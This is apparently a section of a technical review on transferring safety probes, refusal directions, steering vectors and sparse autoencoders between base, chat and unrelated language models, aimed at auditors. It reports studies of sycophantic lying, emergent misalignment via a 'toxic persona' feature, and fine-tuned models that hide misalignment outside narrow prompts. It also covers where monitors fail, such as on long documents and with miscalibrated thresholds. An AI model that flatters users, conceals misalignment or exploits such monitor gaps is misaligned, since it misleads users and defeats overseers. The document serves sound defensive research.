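Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared truth and refusal in the same families of models. Their main example was Llama-3.1-8B, along with Meta's instruction-tuned version and a version that other researchers had made from it with SFT alone. To find a truth direction, they gave the model four labelled examples followed by a new statement, such as one placing a city in a country, and subtracted the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones. They trained each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. The table shows accuracy in percent.

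| Test statements | Base probe on the base model | Instruct model's own probe | Base probe on the instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.1 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.2 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Classes of animals | 97.2 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
| General facts | 77.1 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

A truth probe trained on the base model was about as accurate on the instruct model as a probe trained on the instruct model itself. For statements about cities, the base model's probe was much more accurate on the instruct model than on the base model, so post-training seems to have separated true from false more clearly along a direction that already existed. Steering with the base model's direction to switch an answer between "true" and "false" also had nearly the same effect as steering with the post-trained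 model's own direction.

Du and colleagues also copied individual activations between models to test whether factual knowledge transferred. Activations from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but the reverse often failed. Evidently, post-training keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

The base model's refusal direction had a very low cosine similarity with those of the SFT and instruct models, which were post-trained separately from that base. Each post-trained model refused all 100 harmless requests in a sample when its own refusal direction was added. Adding the base model's direction produced 85% refusals in the SFT model but only 8% in the instruct model, while adding the SFT model's direction to the instruct model produced 98%. Different post-training data therefore led to a similar refusal direction that the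 base model lacked.

The log-odds argument gives a reason for this. In a base model, a harmful request has a limited effect on whether the next words are a refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of the harmful requests, compared with 98% for the instruct model. Post-training makes the first words of the answer depend heavily on harmfulness, which creates a reason to encode the coming refusal. The truth labels already affected the base model's answers, because the four examples in the prompt led it to answer "true" or "false".

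The low cosines may exaggerate the change. Du and colleagues chose the most effective layer and token position for each model's refusal direction, and directions from different places in a network can differ even if training changes nothing. Tsatsos compared the same layer in both models and found only moderate rotation, although his prompts and purpose also differed from Du's. The steering results are better evidence that refusal changed. Tsatsos also cites Nguyen and colleagues, who found that how a model computes refusal depends on the post-training method.

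Refusal directions seem to transfer better from chat models to base models than the reverse. Du and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kissane and colleagues in which refusal directions from chat models also worked in the corresponding base models. Base models can write refusals because their training data contains many, but they are less likely than chat models to start one in response to a harmful request.

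### Sycophantic lying moves away from other lies

A truth direction that survives post-training may still miss some kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic lying, in which a model changes its answer to agree with the user. They asked models science and mathematics questions without any context, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who believed in a particular answer. They counted a response as a sycophantic lie if the model abandoned its original answer for the user's, and used matching cases where it kept its answer as controls.

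They also collected true and false statements of five other kinds, including definitions, logical inferences, facts about the world and facts about fictional stories. In Llama-3.3-70B, a chat model, probes trained on any one of the five kinds worked well on the others but were close to chance on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one, so all the kinds of lie shared a direction, but ordinary statements of fact were not enough to find it.

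The gap was smaller before post-training. In the base versions of the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions, the AUC fell to 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller one. Qwen models showed a similar pattern. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they did not test whether it causes the sycophancy.

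This doesn't contradict Du and colleagues, who tested only plain statements of fact. The direction for factual truth can stay almost unchanged while the representation of sycophantic lies moves away from it. After post-training, a probe could therefore pass a test on facts about cities but miss a kind of dishonesty that post-training makes more common.

Ying and colleagues also found a better way to predict whether a probe will transfer. The ordinary cosine between two probes treats all directions equally, even those along which the activations hardly vary. Their alternative weights each direction by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test data:

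$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The weighted cosine between two probes is the correlation between the scores they give to the test data. For example, the probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0, but if the activations vary independently along the two axes, with a variance of 9 along the first and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Tsatsos likewise found that the angle between safety directions did not predict a probe's performance on a successor model. No one has yet tested the weighted cosine on probes from different stages of training.

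Here too, a direction that detected truth did not always work for steering. Steering with directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering with the direction that detected all kinds made it slightly less confident.

### Reusing steering vectors trained for reasoning

Research on steering vectors for mathematics shows transfer within a model family in more detail, though it doesn't concern safety. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze each model's weights and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer that improved the model's answers to mathematics problems. They then moved the vectors to related models of the same size. A transfer score of 1 means that the transferred vectors helped as much as the model's own, and 0 means that they didn't help.

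| Family | From base to instruct | From instruct to base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 | 0.28 |

Transfer worked better from the base model to its successor than in the other direction, as with the copied activations for factual knowledge. Transfer was less reliable for models with extra training in mathematics. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B made the instruct version of Qwen2.5-7B worse, with a score of −0.34.

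Successful transfer between two models doesn't necessarily mean that they share a direction for a complex ability such as reasoning. When Sinii and colleagues trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it mostly made the answer more likely to begin with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three-quarters of the vector's improvement.

### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Training SAEs takes a lot of compute, so many researchers would like to use one SAE for a base model and all its successors. Tsatsos reports mixed results from earlier work. Kissane and colleagues replaced a chat model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. For Mistral-7B, an SAE trained on the base model preserved 98.85%, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For the first version of Gemma 2B, the base model's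 SAE reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

Individual features can also change even when the average is good. Galichin and colleagues found that base SAEs reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse in three other model families. The base features remained relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns. A feature labelled "violence" in a base model might therefore respond to somewhat different text in the chat model, so the label needs checking again.

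In the diffusion model Dream-7B, the base model's SAEs failed to transfer to the instruction-tuned model only at layer 27, the deepest layer Wang and colleagues tested. At that layer, the base model's SAE degraded the instruction-tuned model's predictions more than an SAE trained on the instruction-tuned model did, and the gap was especially large when the model was answering instructions. Activations near the output have to encode which tokens come next, and instruction tuning changes those tokens. A monitor built on a middle layer should therefore be safer to reuse than one built on the last few layers.

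### Persona features and emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly in many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a direction that the model learned in pretraining and that represents a type of character. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation using an SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model. One of the SAE's features was more effective than any other at steering the original model towards misaligned answers.

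This feature, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" feature, responded most strongly in the pretraining documents to quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations with the chat model, it responded to attempts to get around the model's restrictions, especially attempts to change the assistant's character. The feature kept a recognisable meaning from the base model to the chat model and affected behaviour, which is stronger evidence of reuse than good reconstruction alone.

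Fine-tuning changes only some features. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports fine-tuning four models on three datasets to induce emergent misalignment. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Only 7% to 27% of SAE features changed their average activation at all, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. In all four models, the features that became stronger included ones for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role play.

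Such changes could serve as a warning sign. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reviews earlier work on persona vectors, which are directions for traits such as evil. Models that fine-tuning moved further along one of these vectors showed the trait more strongly. But the paper also describes misaligned models that, after further harmless training, no longer appeared misaligned on general tests and misbehaved only on prompts resembling their training data. Measuring the vector only on ordinary prompts might miss this misalignment.

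Evidence that the direction exists before fine-tuning is less direct. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study by Moskvoretskii and colleagues in which persona vectors from very early in pretraining could still steer the finished model. These vectors appeared earlier than the harmfulness directions in OLMo, though the models and methods differed. Other studies have found that fine-tuning on different harmful datasets moves a model in similar directions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that these fine-tuned models all came from one released checkpoint, so the similarity might not extend to other base models.

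### Finding features that post-training adds

A base model's SAE can't have a feature for a concept that only appears in post-training. Researchers look for such concepts with a crosscoder. Like the universal SAE for vision models, it uses one sparse code $z$ to reconstruct the activations of more than one model, here the base model and the chat model:

$$a_{\text{base}} \approx \sum_i z_i\, b_i, \qquad a_{\text{chat}} \approx \sum_i z_i\, c_i$$

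Each feature has a direction $b_i$ in the base model and a direction $c_i$ in the chat model. If $b_i$ has near-zero length, the feature belongs only to the chat model. If $b_i$ and $c_i$ have similar lengths, the models share the feature, although its two directions may differ.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) deals with a flaw in this method. The usual training penalty grows with the lengths of both directions. If a concept is ten times weaker in the base model than in the chat model, shrinking $b_i$ to zero lowers the penalty and barely affects the reconstruction. The concept then appears new in the chat model, even though the base model represents it weakly.

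Later designs try to separate new features from shared ones more reliably. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model and another part for shared features, and reports that this isolates model-specific features better than the standard design. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) adapts the method to narrow fine-tuning, where the two models differ very little. It trains partly on text generated by both models and reconstructs their activations about as well as a standard crosscoder.

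The number of apparently new features still needs a baseline, because two SAEs can learn different features even from the same model. One option is to train a crosscoder on a base model and a copy given some extra pretraining on ordinary text. The number of features it assigned to only one of these models would be the number of "new" features to expect without instruction tuning or safety training.

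## Moving safety probes and steering vectors between unrelated models

Probes trained on a base model often still work on the chat model fine-tuned from it, because the chat model starts with the base model's coordinates. Two models trained from different random starting weights do not share coordinates, and their activations may also differ in length. Gemma-2 2B's activations contain 2,304 numbers, while Gemma-2 9B's contain 3,584. Before researchers can use a direction from one model in the other, they must work out how the two sets of coordinates correspond.

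### Fitting a map between two models

The usual method has four steps:

1. Run both models on the same texts and record an activation from each, usually at the last token and at a similar relative depth.
2. Find a matrix $M$ and a vector $b$ that predict the target model's activations from the source model's: $h_B \approx M h_A + b$. This is an affine map.
3. Send the probe or steering vector through the map.
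4. Test it on new data, alongside the target model's own direction and some random ones.

The texts used to fit a map between models need no labels. *PRISM* (2026), which moves interventions from smaller models to larger ones, fits its maps on benign inputs only. Most studies fit the map with ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large weights, scaled by $\lambda$. The penalty keeps the fit stable when there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation.

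Probes and steering vectors need different formulas, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain. A steering vector is a change in the activation, so it goes forward through the map, and the constant $b$ cancels. A probe turns an activation into a score, so it needs the map in the opposite direction, transposed:

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^\top w_A$$

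Suppose model A encodes two properties as $(a_1, a_2)$ and model B encodes them as $(a_1, a_1 + a_2)$. Increasing the first property by 1 adds (1, 0) in model A and (1, 1) in model B, so (1, 1) is model B's steering vector for that property. A probe for the same property in model B should read only the first number, so its weights are (1, 0). A probe with weights (1, 1) would compute $2a_1 + a_2$ and mix in the second property. The same formula works for moving both steering vectors and probes only if the linear map between the models is a rotation or reflection.

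Researchers often report recovery, the transferred direction's effect as a share of the effect of the target model's own direction. If the target model's own direction raises refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 92% and the transferred direction raises them from 2% to 74%, recovery is 72/90, or 80%.

### From Gemma-2 2B to Gemma-2 9B

Models from one family are the easiest case, since they share a tokenizer and much of their training data. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of another with an affine map, a technique called stitching. When the upper layers of Gemma-2 2B received mapped activations from the 9B model, the 2B model's next-token loss rose only from 2.52 to 2.73. In the other direction, the 9B model's loss rose from 2.36 to 3.28, evidently because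 the map can't supply what the smaller model never computed.

Chen and colleagues then tested steering vectors that make a model answer in another language. They computed each vector from 100 translated pairs by subtracting the mean activation on the English text from the mean on text in the other language. Vectors carried between the two Gemma models worked well for some languages and failed for others, with better results for more common languages. The ratios of each carried vector's success to that of the model's own vector clustered near 0 and near 1, so the vectors' average success is misleading. Vectors for other kinds of formatting instructions transferred less well.

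Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that an affine map should exist between any two models with the same tokenizer and training data. They reason that such models learn the same underlying features and differ mainly in how they project those features into a smaller space. On most of their multiple-choice tasks, vectors from Gemma-2 2B steered the 9B model about as well as its own vectors did. A refusal vector also had a similar effect whether it came from the 2B or the 9B model. But the refusal test used only 15 responses at each steering strength, so a refusal rate near 50% has a standard error of 13 percentage points, and the test could have missed a moderate difference.

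### The text used to fit the map

Transfer between model families depends heavily on the text used to fit the map. *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, which came from five families and had 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. It transferred three tools between models: a refusal direction, a sentiment probe, and a direction used to pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question. The second and third columns of results cover school science questions (ARC) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

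| Text used to fit the map | Refusal steering, recovery | ARC, recovery | TruthfulQA, recovery | Sentiment, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,400 ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus prompts of the kind the tool reads | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| Mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
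| No map (random direction) | 1% | −150% | −6% | 52.2% |

The target models' own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. Negative recovery means the answers chosen using the direction were worse than those the model gave without it. For refusal, adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts was enough to reach 102%.

A map can't learn anything about a direction along which its training texts don't vary. Ridge regression makes this worse by shrinking directions with little variation. If the training activations have total squared variation $s^2$ along an axis, the map multiplies the carried direction's component along that axis by $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty. For example, if $s^2$ is 99 along the first axis and 1 along the second, a penalty of 1 shrinks the direction (0.6, 0.8) to (0.594, 0.4), which has 72% of the original length and tilts towards the first axis.

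Armstrong and colleagues call this remaining share the coverage score. Refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 averaged 99% recovery, while those below 0.8 averaged 4%. An auditor can calculate the score from the source model alone. However, the score doesn't show which pairs of models correspond well. When the map was fitted on ordinary questions, coverage had almost no correlation with recovery across pairs.

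Successful transfer doesn't always save work. The 32 prompts that repaired the refusal map were also enough to build a refusal direction directly in the target model, with 97% recovery, so transferring the direction is useful mainly as evidence that the two models represent refusal in corresponding ways. Transferring the direction for science answers saved more work because it replaced about 25 labelled questions in the target model.

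### Harmfulness probes across four families

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) transferred probes between six models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families, using maps fitted on 600 sentences from a reading-comprehension dataset. They trained harmfulness probes on one set of prompts and tested them on XSTest, the set of similar-looking safe and unsafe requests that Tsatsos also used. The transferred probes had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for the target models' own probes. With the threshold set to flag 5% of safe prompts, the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe ones, compared with 86% for the target models' own.

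These figures are for probes that use the plain difference between the two class means. Logistic regression probes caught only 51% after transfer. Logistic regression gives extra weight to directions in which the source model's activations barely vary, and those directions matched poorly between models.

Alpman and Altun compared a rotation with ridge regression and several non-linear maps, and the rotation, the most rigid of these, worked best. Ridge regression predicted the target's activations on neutral sentences better, with a mean cosine of 0.71 against 0.60 for the rotation, but its average AUC over four tasks was lower (0.85 against 0.88). It had shrunk the directions that vary little in neutral text, and some of the probes depend on those directions. A rotation avoids this problem because it preserves lengths within the space the neutral sentences span. Armstrong and colleagues addressed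 the same problem by adding prompts that vary along the relevant directions, and got good results from ridge regression.

Truth probes transferred less well than harmfulness probes. On TruthfulQA, transferred probes had an AUC of 0.82, while the target models' own logistic probes reached about 0.9. Sycophancy probes did worse still, with the simple ones dropping from 0.78 to 0.71 and the logistic ones from 0.82 to 0.62. Unlike a prompt's harmfulness, sycophancy depends on the model. On questions where the user pushed for a particular answer, the models often gave in on different ones, so a probe could transfer perfectly and still predict the source model's behaviour rather than the target's. Probes for a model's own deception may well have the same weakness.

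### Steering transfers less reliably than probing

Sadeghi and Becker compared transferred probes with transferred steering vectors in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, using maps fitted on neutral text. The probes, for truthfulness and sentiment, kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over guessing achieved by the target model's own probes. The steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, although nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria. Alpman and Altun studied only probes after their early attempts to write transferred vectors back into a model failed. Armstrong and colleagues' result of 102% for refusal suggests that steering can transfer fully, but they obtained it only after adding harmful and harmless prompts to the map's training text.

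Transferring whole activations to help another model reason is harder. Zhang and Xin report in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) that, without help, a Pythia model's output contained the right answer for 8.8% of questions. Adding activations from another model gave 9.3%, a difference within the noise, and replacing the model's own activations with them brought the figure close to zero.

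### A shared interface for many models

Training a separate map for each ordered pair of models becomes impractical as models are added, since ten models need 90 maps. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) instead connects every model to one shared space of 3,072 dimensions. Each model has a linear adapter into the space and another out of it, and small networks common to all models process the vectors in between. The system learns to reconstruct each model's activations from its own shared vector and from those of the other models. A contrastive loss, InfoNCE, also encourages the same text to have similar shared vectors across models. Adding a model later requires training only its two adapters, on unlabelled text, while everything else stays frozen.

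The space was built from four models (Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B), and OLMo-2-7B was added later. One SAE, trained on the shared vectors of the first four, left 13.2% to 14.5% of the variance unexplained in those models and 10.6% in OLMo. When any two models were given the same text, about 24 of their 32 most active features were the same. The universal SAE for vision models has a similar purpose, but its dictionary is trained for a fixed set of models.

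OLMo's low figure understates its total error because it measures only the error within the shared space. Mapping OLMo's activations into that space and back loses about 27% of their variance, compared with 1% to 2% for the other models. Using the shared SAE's reconstructions raised OLMo's next-token loss by 0.40, while an SAE trained on OLMo alone raised it by 0.13.

Probes trained on the four source models worked on OLMo without adjustment. The probe that separates harmful from benign prompts had an AUC of 0.97 on OLMo, compared with 0.94 to 0.96 on the source models. Some of the other probes were given easier tasks than detecting the concepts they are named for. The toxicity task, for instance, was to separate toxic comments from news articles, which differ in many ways besides toxicity.

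Kim and colleagues also chose models that were likely to work. They fitted a linear map between each candidate and a Llama model, then checked how often a mapped activation was closest to the correct one of 4,096 texts. Four candidates passed, with at least 98.6% matched correctly, and five failed with less than 5%, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. Identifying one text among thousands is a much stricter test than transferring one direction, and Armstrong and colleagues successfully used a Mistral 7B model as a source. Failing this test therefore suggests that a particular probe may not transfer, but doesn't prove it.

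### From text to images

Llama, Qwen, Gemma and the other models in these tests are all autoregressive. The successful transfers show that directions can carry over between models with different starting weights, sizes, tokenizers and training data, but not whether they can do so when the training objective differs.

In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (October 2026), Zeng, Subramani and colleagues tested moving steering vectors between text and images within one model, rather than between models. Their three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, generate words and pieces of images as one sequence of tokens with the same weights, so a vector needs no map. For each concept, the researchers made 100 pairs of sentences, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of edited images. They averaged the differences within each set of pairs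 to get a vector, then added it while the model generated the other kind of output. The table shows recovery relative to a vector made from the same kind of data as the output, averaged over models and layers.

| Concept | Text vector on images | Image vector on text |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Distance | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Cleanness | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Size | 1.12 | 0.32 |
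| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Average of all eight concepts | 1.04 | 0.68 |

Values above 1 don't necessarily mean that transfer was excellent. In Emu3.5 and Liquid, vectors made from images steered images poorly, so text vectors had a lower standard to meet. In UniAR, where both kinds of vector worked well, recovery in the middle layers was 84% on images and 74% on text.

Text and image activations occupy separate regions even when their concept directions are similar. In UniAR's middle layers, the average happy image was more than ten times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image, yet the happy-sad vectors from text and images had a cosine similarity of 0.47. A probe's weights might therefore carry over from text to images, but its threshold would not, because the two kinds of input have different average activations. Zeng and colleagues tested no safety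 concepts, and all three models share the same next-token objective, so these results are about transfer between types of data, not between training objectives.

### Safety concepts under other objectives

Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found a refusal direction in masked diffusion language models.

There is less evidence about encoders. Alpman and Altun's baseline was a classifier built on MiniLM, a small encoder that turns sentences into vectors. It had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, compared with 0.97 for the transferred probes. MiniLM is much smaller than the language models and learned from different data, so the gap can't be attributed to its training objective. None of these studies compares harmfulness or truth directions in a masked encoder, a contrastive text embedder or CLIP with those in an autoregressive model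 matched for data and size.

Researchers could fit an affine map between a matched encoder and decoder, such as an Ettin pair, because fitting one requires only paired activations. The softmax theorems don't guarantee that the map will be accurate. The result would need to be compared with a baseline map between two autoregressive models trained from different starting weights.

### What an auditor can rely on

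For open-weight autoregressive models of moderate size, an auditor can reasonably expect a harmfulness probe carried over from another model to rank short prompts almost as well as one trained on the target model itself. Using either probe requires access to the target's activations, which companies that offer a model only through an API don't usually provide. If the labelled prompts are still available, training a new probe on the target takes little compute and usually works better. Carrying one over makes more sense when the prompts have been deleted or are confidential.

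Before relying on a transferred probe, the auditor should add relevant unlabelled prompts to the map's training text and compute the coverage score. The auditor should also check that the transferred direction outperforms random directions and a classifier that only counts words. The test prompts should include long documents. When Alpman and Altun hid malicious instructions in texts of about 4,000 tokens, the AUC of transferred probes fell to between 0.72 and 0.76. Native probes trained on short prompts did little better, at 0.77, while a word-counting classifier reached 0.84.

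As with probes reused within a model family, the auditor has to set a new threshold using benign prompts from the place where the monitor will run. When Alpman and Altun set the threshold for 5% false alarms on another dataset, carried probes flagged 31% of XSTest's safe prompts and native ones flagged 27%. Even with a correct threshold, if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, a carried probe with 5% false alarms would flag about 50,000 harmless prompts and 810 harmful ones in every million. A native probe would catch about 50 more harmful prompts. For a rare harm, the false alarms matter much more than the loss from transfer, so either probe is better suited to choosing prompts for a closer check than to blocking them.

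An auditor who transfers a steering vector to another model should measure the intended change at several strengths, compare it with the effect of random vectors of the same length, and check that the vector doesn't degrade the model's ordinary text. For concepts defined by the model's behavior, such as sycophancy, the auditor needs labels collected from the target model.
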